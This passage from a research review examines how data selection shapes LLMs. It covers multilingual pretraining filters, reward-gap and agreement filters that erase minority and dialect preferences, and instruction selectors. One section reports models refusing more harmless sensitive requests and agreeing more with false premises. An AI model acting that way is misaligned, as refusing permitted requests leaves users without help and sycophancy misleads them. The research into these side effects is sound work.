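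Real embeddings separate languages less cleanly, and Chinese did keep 17.6% of the tokens with the exam-question target. But changing the target set moves the average, and even a small shift can matter with a 6% budget. Portuguese may have done well because four of the six languages are Romance languages, which would pull the average towards them. Fan and Jaggi attribute the failure to the differences between languages and to a weak embedding model.

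### Why the adaptive selector behaved differently

DAiSy doesn't measure distance from an average. It ranks recently used documents by an influence score, computed from gradients as the model trains, and fits a linear formula that predicts the rank from the embedding:

s_t(x) = w_t · φ(x)

The weights w_t are refitted every ten steps, so a Chinese document can score well if similar documents have recently helped, regardless of where it lies relative to other languages.

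With high-quality web pages as the target, DAiSy selected a fairly even mix of languages, with about 20% of its tokens in Spanish, 20% in German and 25–30% in Chinese. The resulting model's loss on exam questions was 3.244, much lower than with random selection and slightly lower than the 3.274 of a model trained only on high-quality pages.

The result was much worse when the target was exam questions. The question set was balanced across languages, yet DAiSy drew about 80% of its tokens from Chinese. Loss on held-out text in the other five languages rose sharply. Average loss on the exam questions was still slightly lower than with random selection (3.500 against 3.526), so that average did not show the serious harm to five of the six languages.

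The experiments don't isolate the reason. Because the target loss is an average, a language with larger gradients could dominate it, much as MMLU's larger influence scores dominated LESS. DAiSy also learns only from documents it has selected, so if it stops choosing Italian, for example, it gets no new evidence about whether Italian would help.

A related English experiment used a sample of ordinary web pages, balanced across 16 topics, as the target set. DAiSy then kept each topic close to its natural share, but the model did no better than with random selection. The target sets that improved test results also shifted the mix of topics, mainly towards science.

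These effects can outlast pretraining. Fan and Jaggi fine-tuned English models with 720 million parameters on a public instruction dataset for up to five passes. On questions in chat format, the models pretrained on data selected by DAiSy stayed 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points ahead of the one pretrained on random data. If the benefits of selection survive instruction tuning, the losses for a neglected language might too, but the experiment covered only English.

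The multilingual models were very small. They scored between 25.7% and 27.3% on one of the two exam benchmarks, where guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the losses and language shares are more informative than these scores. A larger model might also transfer more of what it learns between languages, which would reduce the effect of an uneven language mix.

### Selecting multilingual instructions

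Instruction data often contain little text in languages other than English. *M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.01% of the instruction examples for Llama 3 were multilingual. A selector that removes some of these examples reduces an already small set.

Researchers used seven common selectors to choose 1%, 3% or 5% of 97,696 demonstrations in 31 languages from the Aya dataset. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the selected examples, then tested the models on six benchmarks covering 22 languages. The selectors included LESS, three scores for text quality, and methods that favour varied examples or ones close to a target set.

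The results depended heavily on the model. Compared with training on all the data, LESS improved Llama's results by an average of 4.9% but lowered Qwen's by 7.4%. Random selection did the opposite, lowering Llama's results by 6.4% and improving Qwen's by 4.2%. All seven selectors did worse than random selection on Qwen, and four of the seven also did worse on Llama. These are averages across languages, so they don't show which languages lost most.

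The researchers then added a step before the ordinary selectors. It looks at how the model represents each example and calculates

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other examples in the same language and b is the average distance to examples in the nearest other language. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. If a is 4 and b is 3, it is −0.25, which means that the example lies closer to another language than to its own. The step keeps the top 20% within *each* language, so no language can lose its place to another at this stage.

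Adding it helped low-resource languages, those with little text available, more than high-resource ones in eight of ten comparisons across five benchmarks and the two models. On a general-knowledge test, for example, Llama's results improved by 9.5% in low-resource languages and 0.3% in high-resource ones, and Qwen's improved by 12.0% and 1.0%. On a reading-comprehension test, results in low-resource languages barely improved.

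Part of the benefit probably comes from which examples remain, since protecting each language's share can't explain all of it. Random selection already keeps languages in roughly their original proportions, yet adding the step before it cut Llama's average shortfall from 6.4% to 2.2%. The comparison doesn't establish that ordinary selectors had harmed low-resource languages, because it measures the improvement over those selectors, not how they compare with random selection.

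### A quality score for local detail

Zhao and colleagues tried to build local knowledge into M-DaQ's quality score. They used pairs of answers in 18 languages, about 2,300 pairs per language, each made up of a poor original and an expert's revision. The originals had factual errors, awkward translation or a poor fit with the local culture. They trained a scoring model on these pairs to rate the revised answers higher.

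The method first takes the examples with the highest scores. For every six of these, it adds one example from a cluster of similar examples that the selection doesn't yet cover, choosing the best one remaining in that cluster. A rare kind of request can therefore be selected despite a mediocre score if it forms its own cluster, but this step doesn't protect it if it shares a cluster with common requests.

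Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data selected this way from a multilingual version of Alpaca, and another on the full dataset. An AI judge compared their answers. The M-DaQ model's win rate averaged 60.2% on one set of instructions and about 63% on the two rounds of another. The gains were larger for lower-resource languages such as Tagalog and Malay than for Dutch and Polish. This is some of the best evidence that selection can help smaller languages in instruction tuning.

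This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the win rate counts ties as wins. If two equally good models tied on 20% of questions and split the rest, each would have a win rate of 60%. Human experts also preferred M-DaQ, with average win rates of 78% to 85%, but they assessed only Japanese, Korean, Russian, Portuguese, Greek and French, none of which was among the languages singled out for especially large gains.

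There was also no random baseline of the same size, and the amount of data mattered. In a separate test on eight languages, models trained on 1,000 selected examples did best. Using 10,000 selected examples lowered the win rate by 10.1%, more than the 6.2% drop from using all 52,000 without selection. Part of M-DaQ's advantage at other sizes might therefore come from training on less data.

### Well-graded examples that don't help

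A grader can also be wrong about which examples are useful in a small language. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested this in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They trained a small text classifier to identify news topics or the sentiment of short texts, so this wasn't instruction tuning. For each language and task, they used 64 real examples and 64 machine-written ones, chosen in one of five ways.

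Two of the selectors began with strict checks that rejected examples if they were too similar to the test data, gave away the label through superficial features, or failed a rewriting test. In that test, a language model rewrote the example to change its label, and a classifier had to recognise the new label. The table gives averages over the eight combinations of language and task. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, giving each class equal weight.

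| How the 64 examples were chosen | Labels an AI judge accepted | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| First ones generated | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality grade, as in AlpaGasus | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Strict checks, then random choice | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Strict checks, then ranking | 90.4% | 0.163 |

All four selectors raised the share of labels the judge accepted, but only the AlpaGasus method improved the classifier on average. The rank correlation between the judge's verdicts and F1, calculated separately for each combination of language and task, averaged 0.04, with four correlations positive and four negative.

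A strict filter can work badly in a particular language, such as Amharic. Only 33.4% of Amharic examples passed the rewriting test, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages. On Amharic news, the selector with strict checks and ranking had an F1 of 0.105, against 0.286 for taking the first examples generated. If the models behind the test know Amharic poorly, they may reject good examples by mistake. For Hausa sentiment, though, the same selector raised F1 from 0.168 to 0.375.

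The evidence is weak. Ha Xuan and colleagues used a single random seed, and in three of the eight combinations nearly all the selectors produced the same poor result. Without those three, the correlation between the five selectors' average label quality and average F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.50. When the two selectors with the highest label accuracy are each compared with taking the first examples, the confidence intervals for the difference include zero. The experiment is a reason not to choose a filter by label quality alone, but it doesn't show that filtering made these classifiers worse.

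### When filtering helps smaller languages

Filtering can help a model learn low-resource languages because the available text is often poor. Some small Wikipedia editions, for example, contain many one-line and duplicate articles. Keeping every page would preserve the language's share of the data, but the extra pages would add little worth learning.

A small language may not have enough good text to train its own quality filter. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried training a classifier on many languages together. It learned to distinguish good examples, such as encyclopedia text and instruction data, from random web pages. They then pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on the text it selected.

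| Average accuracy | No filter | Filter trained on that language | Filter trained on many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |

Both filters beat no filtering, and the multilingual one did best in both languages. A filter trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic even chose French text that led to higher average accuracy than the text chosen by a French filter. Turki and colleagues caution that the classifier may be recognising common formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles, instead of quality in a deeper sense. If so, it could still favour encyclopedic writing over the everyday language of the same speakers, as GPT-3's filter did in English.

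The filters didn't produce the kind of imbalance seen in the similarity experiment because each one ranked documents within a single language, comparing French pages only with other French pages, for example. The main tests covered French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, which all have many speakers and a lot of online text, so the argument for using the filters on much smaller languages depends largely on the idea that quality signals transfer between languages.

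Even within one language, the share of text kept can matter as much as the filter. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of the text instead of 10%, the French score rose from 40.64% to 42.09%. That gain of about 1.5 percentage points is larger than the multilingual filter's advantage over the single-language filter in either Chinese or Spanish.

Keeping a percentage of the data that suits a language with plenty of text can also leave too little in a language with less. Training for the planned length on 10% of the Arabic data required repeating it ten times, while models in the other languages saw each token at most twice. Keeping more of the Arabic data would reduce the repetition but let in lower-scoring pages.

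Applying one raw-score cutoff to every language would be even riskier. The Nordic filter ranked French documents well but scored 90% of them below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.5 would have removed nearly all the French text, including many of the pages that made the filter successful.

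## What is lost when preference data are filtered by reward score or agreement?

A quality filter scores one text at a time, but a filter for preference data checks a choice between two responses, so it can discard someone's opinion as well as their way of writing. A pair with a clear prompt and two fluent responses can still be removed because most people, or most models, would have chosen the other response.

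### Two common filters

A reward-gap filter scores both responses in a pair with a reward model and subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. It keeps the pair if this gap, Δr, is above a threshold.

With a threshold of zero, the filter keeps every pair where the reward model agrees with the label. A higher threshold keeps only pairs where the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Some developers flip the pairs with negative gaps instead of dropping them, so the rejected response becomes the chosen one.

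Most reward models treat the gap as a statement about probability:

P(chosen response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr))

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90% of people should prefer the chosen response. The difficulty-based method from Qi and colleagues starts by selecting the pairs that a reward-gap filter would discard.

An agreement filter needs several judgements of the same pair, from people or models. The developer uses the majority choice as the label, then drops or relabels pairs on which the judgements are too divided. The strictest version keeps only pairs on which all the judgements agree.

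Both filters assume that a disputed label is probably a mistake, but it can also be a sincere minority preference.

### How a view held by one person in ten disappears

Suppose that 90% of people who ask for feedback on their writing want a blunt reply and 10% want a gentle one. A developer collects 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one blunt reply and one gentle one, and randomly chosen annotators label them without mistakes.

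With one annotator per pair, about 100 labels favour the gentle reply. With three annotators and a majority vote, the gentle reply wins only if at least two of the three prefer it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That leaves 28 pairs. If the developer then drops every pair without a unanimous vote, the gentle reply is left with one of the original 1,000 pairs (0.1³ × 1,000).

A reward-gap filter can remove the minority view even if the developer never takes a vote. A reward model trained on the single labels learns a gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in favour of the blunt reply. Every pair labelled "gentle" then has a gap of −2.2, so the filter removes it.

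| Rule | Pairs favouring blunt | Pairs favouring gentle | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 972 | 28 | 0 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 729 | 1 | 270 |
| One annotator, then drop negative gaps | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| One annotator, then flip negative gaps | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

How much this matters depends on whether the model can identify who is asking. If it can't, and must give a single reply, the blunt one suits most people with or without the filter. Even then, filtering hides from the developer that one person in ten disagrees, which might have been a reason to train the model to ask first.

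If the request contains a clue, such as the user's dialect or a remark about being nervous, the model could have learned to use it from the 100 labels. A good reward model might use the same clue and give those pairs a positive gap, so the filter would keep them. But the reward model can learn this only if its own training data include enough people who want gentle feedback.

### What developers filter in practice

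In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with the FsfairX reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in 70–80% of pairs, so a filter that kept only those pairs would remove 20–30% of the data.

They used these scores to build a new mixture, UltraMix. To qualify for the first version, a pair needed a positive gap, a prompt that a language model rated good or excellent, and a chosen response that scored above a cutoff, which was the 25th percentile for most datasets. The result was 37% smaller than the best single dataset, TuluDPO, and models trained on it did slightly better on average over 14 tests.

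On a test of following precise instructions, though, the score fell from 80.4% to 79.4% for a Llama model and from 78.0% to 77.3% for a Qwen model. Djuhera and colleagues traced this to the mix of tasks. Reasoning prompts made up 19.0% of TuluDPO but 5.8% of the new mixture, and requests for information fell from 48.6% to 28.5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives TuluDPO's share of information requests as 38%, so the size of that drop is uncertain.)

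They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 reasoning and information pairs with high reward scores but prompts of only average quality. The instruction-following scores rose to 81.1% and 79.9%. Since those 3,000 pairs had failed on prompt quality, the reward filter was probably not the only cause of the imbalance.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked with a much larger set of 40 million pairs. People first verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, using search engines and other tools. The researchers trained one reward model on the human-verified labels alone, and another on labels from language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples. They used both reward models, with language models as additional judges, to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

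Liu and colleagues trained their main models on the 26 million pairs that passed the filter. For an experimental model, they also took pairs from the 14 million discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them back. That model averaged 88.6 over seven tests, compared with 85.8 when trained without the swapped pairs.

Human judges reviewed random samples of kept and flipped pairs to check whether the filter was removing errors. They agreed with the original label on 86% of the kept pairs and with the new label on 92% of the flipped ones, which is good evidence that most of the flips corrected mistakes.

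Other reward models may not do this safely. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check with two older reward models combined, people agreed with only 60% of the flips. The other 40% would have replaced labels that people supported.

Liu and colleagues put every pair that originally had a human label into the first, closely supervised stage. The large automatic stage handled the rest, so the labels it reversed didn't come directly from human annotators. Such a label could still reflect a minority view by chance, but the simpler explanation is that the model mislabeled the pair.

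Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, used an agreement filter to build a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They first discarded 23% of examples because the criteria for judging them were invalid, then 15% because the three annotators, all PhD students in computer science, had conflicting preferences.

Each example came with a written criterion, and the annotators judged which response met it better, so their disagreements are more likely to reflect unclear cases than different values. A test that leaves out the disputed pairs can't show how well a reward model handles them, though dropping them doesn't remove anything from a model's training data.

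### Mistakes or minority views?

Agreement rates alone can't tell a developer whether a dataset contains careless labels or divided opinions. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, give an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. Suppose that everyone really prefers the same response in each pair, but each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

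(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, which gives e ≈ 0.245

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 24.5% of people sincerely prefer the less popular response in every pair. Two randomly chosen annotators again agree 63% of the time. An agreement filter would improve the data if the disagreement came from mistakes, but here it would remove the preferences of about a quarter of the population.

Real datasets surely contain both mistakes and sincere minority choices, and a filter can mostly remove mistakes while erasing a small group's views. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels go against the majority, of which 185 are mistakes and 15 are sincere choices by members of a small group. A filter that flips all 200 is right 92.5% of the time, yet it reverses every choice that set the group apart. The 92% that Liu and colleagues measured is compatible with such a loss. If the checkers share the majority's view, they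 may count those 15 flips as corrections.

The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to show annotators the same pairs again after a delay. If annotators disagree entirely because of independent mistakes, they will match their own earlier choices only 63% of the time, as often as they match each other's. If they disagree entirely because of stable differences in opinion, they will repeat their choices every time.

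Having many annotators per pair and knowing something about them helps distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference, because shared views should cluster among annotators more than mistakes do. Written reasons can also show whether someone misread the prompt or wanted something different.

Few preference datasets contain this information, but Community Alignment has much of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

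Ten annotators are still too few to settle a single case, because about a third of such groups would include nobody with a view that 10% of people hold. But many of the annotators judged a lot of conversations, so researchers can test whether the same people dissent in the same direction across prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some views are missing before anyone applies a filter. On average across 21 language models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

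If someone grieving would like a reply that mentions their faith and both responses are secular, choosing either one doesn't record that preference. The filter doesn't cause the resulting gap, because the preference was missing from the data before filtering.

### Are the scorers neutral?

Even if disagreement is mostly noise, a filter can harm a group when the reward model makes more mistakes on that group's text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested for such mistakes with 1,843 preference pairs from a standard benchmark. The researchers used rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and assumed that translation didn't change which response was better.

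All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the translated pairs. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

A filter that keeps pairs with positive gaps retains correctly labelled pairs at a rate equal to its accuracy on them. The enrichment ratio for African American Language would be about 0.74/0.78, or 0.95, so one pass would cause a fairly small loss. Flipping labels would do more harm, because it would reverse 26% of the correct labels in African American Language, compared with 22% in mainstream English.

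Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each reward model gave to the same response in mainstream English and in translation into African American Language. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher. But on 2,365 texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference.

Part of the penalty may be for awkward writing produced by the translation rules. Linguistics students who speak African American Language rated the output of the rules for pronunciation-based spellings 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts don't look much like chatbot replies either, since they were mostly social media posts, and they were scored without a prompt.

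Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent differences. Ten reward models scored correct answers to reasoning problems. Each problem was written in both standard American English and African American Language, and the answer was identical for both versions. Eight models gave significantly different average scores depending on the variety, but the direction changed with the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American Language. None of these differences was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation.

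Which dialect a reward model scored higher could also change with training. One 8-billion-parameter reward model built on a base model scored standard English 0.41 points higher on average than African American Language, while a version built on an instruction-tuned model scored African American Language 0.19 points higher. When Yang had the reward models score single words and word fragments, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard English texts.

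The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Yang changed only the question, while Mire and colleagues also changed the responses. Given both results, a uniform bias against African American Language is unlikely, but errors that vary with the task and model could still affect a filter.

Whether lower scores for one group of prompts affect selection depends on the type of filter. Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt in dialect half a point lower. The gap between the two responses in a pair stays the same, so a reward-gap filter would keep the same pairs. A filter that sets a minimum score for the chosen response would drop more of them.

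A reward-gap filter goes wrong when only one response is in dialect. Suppose a user chose a dialect reply that should score 0.3 higher than the alternative. If the reward model penalizes dialect by 0.5, the gap becomes −0.2, and the filter drops or flips the pair. This may be common for users who prefer replies in their own dialect. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

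FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues used for UltraMix, was among those 17 models. Its accuracy fell by only 2 points on the translated pairs, a statistically insignificant drop. It gave lower scores to translated responses, with an effect size of 0.71 (0.8 is conventionally large), but the effect size for human-written text was 0.05. If the translated texts are representative, UltraMix's minimum score is therefore a bigger risk to dialect speakers than its gap rule. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang filtered a dataset and trained a model on what was left, so the effect on users remains unmeasured.

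Reward models may also have trouble recognising unfamiliar preferences in ordinary English. Galatolo and Beloucif examined how small language models internally represent chosen and rejected responses from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots. The two kinds of response formed distinct groups in pretrained models, but the distinction shrank or disappeared after alignment training. They take this as a sign that aligned models are poor judges of the preferences of people outside the mainstream. The evidence is indirect, since distances between internal representations don't measure how many pairs a filter would get wrong.

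### Replies in the user's own variety

Preference training can treat dialects differently even when the model's replies look the same for everyone. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of training after pretraining. They wrote 287 requests in Standard English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American Language and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. They measured how far the replies adopted the features of the user's variety. A score of 0 means the replies to the two versions of a request were equally standard, and a score of 1 means they differed as much as the requests did.

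Replies became more standard as training went on. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after training on demonstrations and 0.058 after preference training. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 0.060. The score for African American Language started at only 0.022 and fell to nearly zero after training on demonstrations. So most of the gap between British spelling and African American Language existed before preference training.

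Kou and colleagues also looked at what each stage made more likely. For every request they prepared two replies with the same content, one standard and one matching the user's variety. If c is the change in a reply's average log-probability per token during a stage, the matching bonus is

[c(matched) − c(standard), given the dialect request] − [c(matched) − c(standard), given the Standard English request]

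A positive bonus means that the stage favoured the matched reply more when the user wrote in that variety. For the same OLMo model, the bonus from preference training was −0.018 for African American Language and 0.002 for British spelling. After adjusting for each reply's length and how likely it was beforehand, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American Language and Singlish in all ten families.

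The evidence is weaker than ten out of ten suggests. Kou and colleagues designed that comparison after registering their plans. The analysis they had registered gave a result in the same direction in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two. The comparison also mostly compares spelling with grammar, so social prestige may not explain the difference.

Without a comparison of filtered and unfiltered data, these results don't show that selection caused the difference. Relevant examples were also rare, as detectors found dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in one preference dataset and 0.64% in another.

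Protecting that small share from a filter might not be enough. Kou and colleagues added pairs to the preference data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, with a dialect reply as the chosen response and a standard one as the rejected response. Adding 1,000 pairs (0.8% of the data) or even 20,000 had no effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain. The model started to match its users more only with 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, but it then overused Singlish and replied in dialect to people who had written in Standard English.

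To correct this, they built "calibrated accommodation pairs" from three versions of each reply: standard, matched to the user, and exaggerated. For dialect users, the matched version ranks above the other two. For Standard English users, the standard version ranks above the exaggerated one. These pairs also made up a third of the data. The calibrated pairs raised the matching score by 0.173, compared with 0.043 for the simpler pairs, with no detectable increase in dialect for Standard English users.

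The calibrated pairs failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. The model didn't match the amount of dialect in the user's writing closely enough, barely responded when that amount changed, and still used some dialect when asked for Standard English. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the matching score rose by only 0.017.

Some users may not want a chatbot to match their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Developers would need to ask speakers before treating replies in standard English as a loss.

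### Keeping the pairs that a reward model gets wrong

A reward-gap filter drops the pairs where a person disagrees with the reward model. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) use the same score to keep those pairs. They wanted separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, and took the preferences from PRISM. They score each pair with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, and keep the pair only if that model gives the person's choice a probability below a threshold, such as 50%.

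The method then gives less weight to the pairs with the largest disagreements:

W = min(exp(Δr / β), 1)

Here Δr is the global model's gap, which is negative when its ranking differs from the person's choice, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a choice gets a weight of 0.67 if the global model gives it a 40% probability, and 0.11 if the model gives it 10%.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries for a small reward model that started as a copy of the global one.

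| Training data | All test pairs | Test pairs the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs the global model gets wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Threshold raised to 70%, weights tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone lowered overall accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, though weighting restored most of the lost accuracy. Filtering had left only training examples where the model's starting judgement was wrong, so the model probably learned to reverse that judgement even where it had been right.

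The score did contain useful information. In a separate comparison where both groups of pairs had weights, selecting pairs with the global model gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. But the version with the highest overall accuracy in the table also kept pairs where the global model mildly agreed with the person. On the pairs that the global model got wrong, that version did barely better than training on everything. With a larger reward model, filtering and weighting together gave 61.4% accuracy, lower than the 62.9% from using all the data.

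Other methods weight the data in the opposite direction. Oh and colleagues describe OPTune, which emphasises pairs with large reward gaps, and Mallows-DPO, which emphasises pairs on which people agree. Oh and colleagues chose to give large disagreements less weight because they expect more of them to be mistakes. They didn't test this by asking people to repeat their choices, and a strongly held minority view would lose weight in the same way. In the feedback example, each sincere vote for a gentle reply would count for about a ninth of a full vote, the same as a careless click.

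## Does selecting instructions and training prompts change how unusual requests are handled?

Filters for preference pairs are used to choose between responses. Developers also select demonstrations before preference training and prompts for reinforcement learning after it, and both choices affect which requests the model is trained on. An unusual request might be one that sounds dangerous but isn't, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, or one the model answers correctly only once in a hundred attempts.

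### Better scores and more refusals

Zeng and colleagues, whose quality filter increased refusals of harmless requests, compared several ways to choose demonstrations from the same pool of about 300,000, which covered conversation, reasoning, coding, factual questions, advice and safety. A loss selector kept the demonstrations that the model currently predicted worst, a quality selector kept the highest-rated ones, and a diversity selector spread its choices across topics. Every run used the same Llama model, training settings and number of tokens. The researchers ran each selector with three random seeds at budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%.

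The table gives results at the 10% budget. Sycophancy errors are cases where the model goes along with a false premise or a leading opinion. The last row shows a constrained selector designed to limit side effects.

| Selector | Task score | Harmless sensitive requests refused | Sycophancy errors | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 184 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 11.3% | 28.5% | 202 |
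| Quality | 71.6 | 14.4% | 26.8% | 207 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 10.4% | 25.4% | 189 |
| Constrained | 71.4 | 10.5% | 25.2% | 190 |

A developer has a good reason to use the quality selector, since the 10% of the pool it selected gave a higher task score than a random 25% (71.6 against 70.6). If harmless sensitive requests make up 1% of use, the extra refusals affect only about one request in 2,000. That would barely change an average over all requests, but the people who make these requests are refused 50% more often.

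The selected data largely explain these changes. The table below gives enrichment ratios for three features of the responses.

| Selector | Long answers | Refusal phrases | Agreement with the user's premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Quality | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Diversity | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Constrained | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The quality selector had the highest ratio for refusal phrases, and its model refused the most harmless requests. The loss selector had the highest ratio for agreement, and its model was the most sycophantic. The loss selector's data also over-represented refusal phrases, yet its model refused fewer harmful requests than the random baseline did. The ratios don't fully predict behavior, because it also matters which requests the refusals answer.

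Zeng and colleagues also combine their measures into one drift index, which doesn't seem to match its own definition. It should divide each change by the standard deviation of that measure across random seeds, then take the length of the resulting vector:

D = √( Σⱼ (Δⱼ / σⱼ)² )

The separate measures are a better guide than the index, because the 0.36 reported for the quality selector is hard to believe. The index can't be smaller than any single term in the sum. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 4.8 points with this selector, so σ for refusals would have to be at least 13 points. That seems too large for runs with an average refusal rate of 9.6%, particularly when the task score varied by only 0.4 points. An index of 0.36 would also mean that the selector changed behaviour by less than an ordinary change of seed does.

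Those measures have their own weakness, since they rest on only three seeds. Zeng and colleagues count a measure as changed if a 95% bootstrap interval over the seeds excludes zero. With three seeds, this requires little more than all three differences having the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance.

The experiment also didn't test particular languages, dialects or rare kinds of request. A single refusal rate doesn't show whether the additional refusals were spread evenly over sensitive topics or fell almost entirely on one, such as questions about drug use.

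### Keeping the mix of behaviours fixed

The constrained selector starts from an ordinary utility score and penalises any change in the mix of behaviours. It looks for the set S, within the budget, that maximises

Σ s(x) + λ c(S) − ρ ‖μ(S) − μ(pool)‖²

Here s(x) is the utility score of a demonstration, c(S) rewards coverage, and μ lists the proportions of each labelled feature, such as refusals, long answers or coding questions. The constants λ and ρ set how much the last two terms matter. In practice, the selector adds one demonstration at a time. If the set already contains too many refusals, the selector penalizes another refusal and favors a direct answer.

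The constrained selector worked well on the measures that Zeng and colleagues checked. It kept 3.5 of the 3.7 points that the quality selector had gained in task score, and its model refused only 10.5% of harmless sensitive requests. Balancing topics alone helped much less. The reported drift in answer length was 12.3 with the plain quality selector, 10.8 with topic balancing, 4.4 with style balancing, and 3.1 with the full method. A developer who checks only that every subject is still present could therefore miss a large change in how the model answers.

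The method has two limitations for rare requests: it can only protect features that someone has labelled, and it matches each feature separately. Suppose 5% of a pool are refusals and 5% are health questions, most of which get a proper answer. A selected set of 100 demonstrations with five refusals and five health questions matches both proportions, even if all five health questions are refused. To prevent this, the developer would have to label refused health questions as a separate feature.

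### Effects on later training

Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, so a selector also affects the model that the next stage starts from. Three of the same researchers studied this in Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their argument starts from the effect of one small training step on the loss of the next task:

L_next(θ − ηg) ≈ L_next(θ) − η g · ∇L_next(θ)

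Suppose a model has two parameters, and only the first matters for the current task and only the second for the next one. Training on one set of examples changes the parameters by (1, 0), and training on another changes them by (1, 1). Both updates help the current task equally, but only the second helps the next task. Selecting examples by current performance would not favor the second set.

The main experiment trains an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn, with a 25% budget at each stage. The gradient selector picks examples with large gradients. The utility-diversity selector combines a utility score with variety. The long-horizon selector also does this, but adds a small sample of possible future tasks and a penalty for repeatedly choosing the same kinds of example.

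| Selector | Current stage | Early learning on the next stage | Forgetting of earlier stages | Unfamiliar inputs | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 | 41.7 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| Utility-diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
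| Long-horizon | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 53.1 |

The loss, gradient and quality selectors beat random selection on the current stage but did worse on every other measure, including forgetting. With the gradient selector, scores were 7.5 points lower than with random selection on unfamiliar inputs and 8.1 points lower on the weakest task. Unfamiliar inputs are the closest thing here to unusual requests, though the results aren't broken down by type of input.

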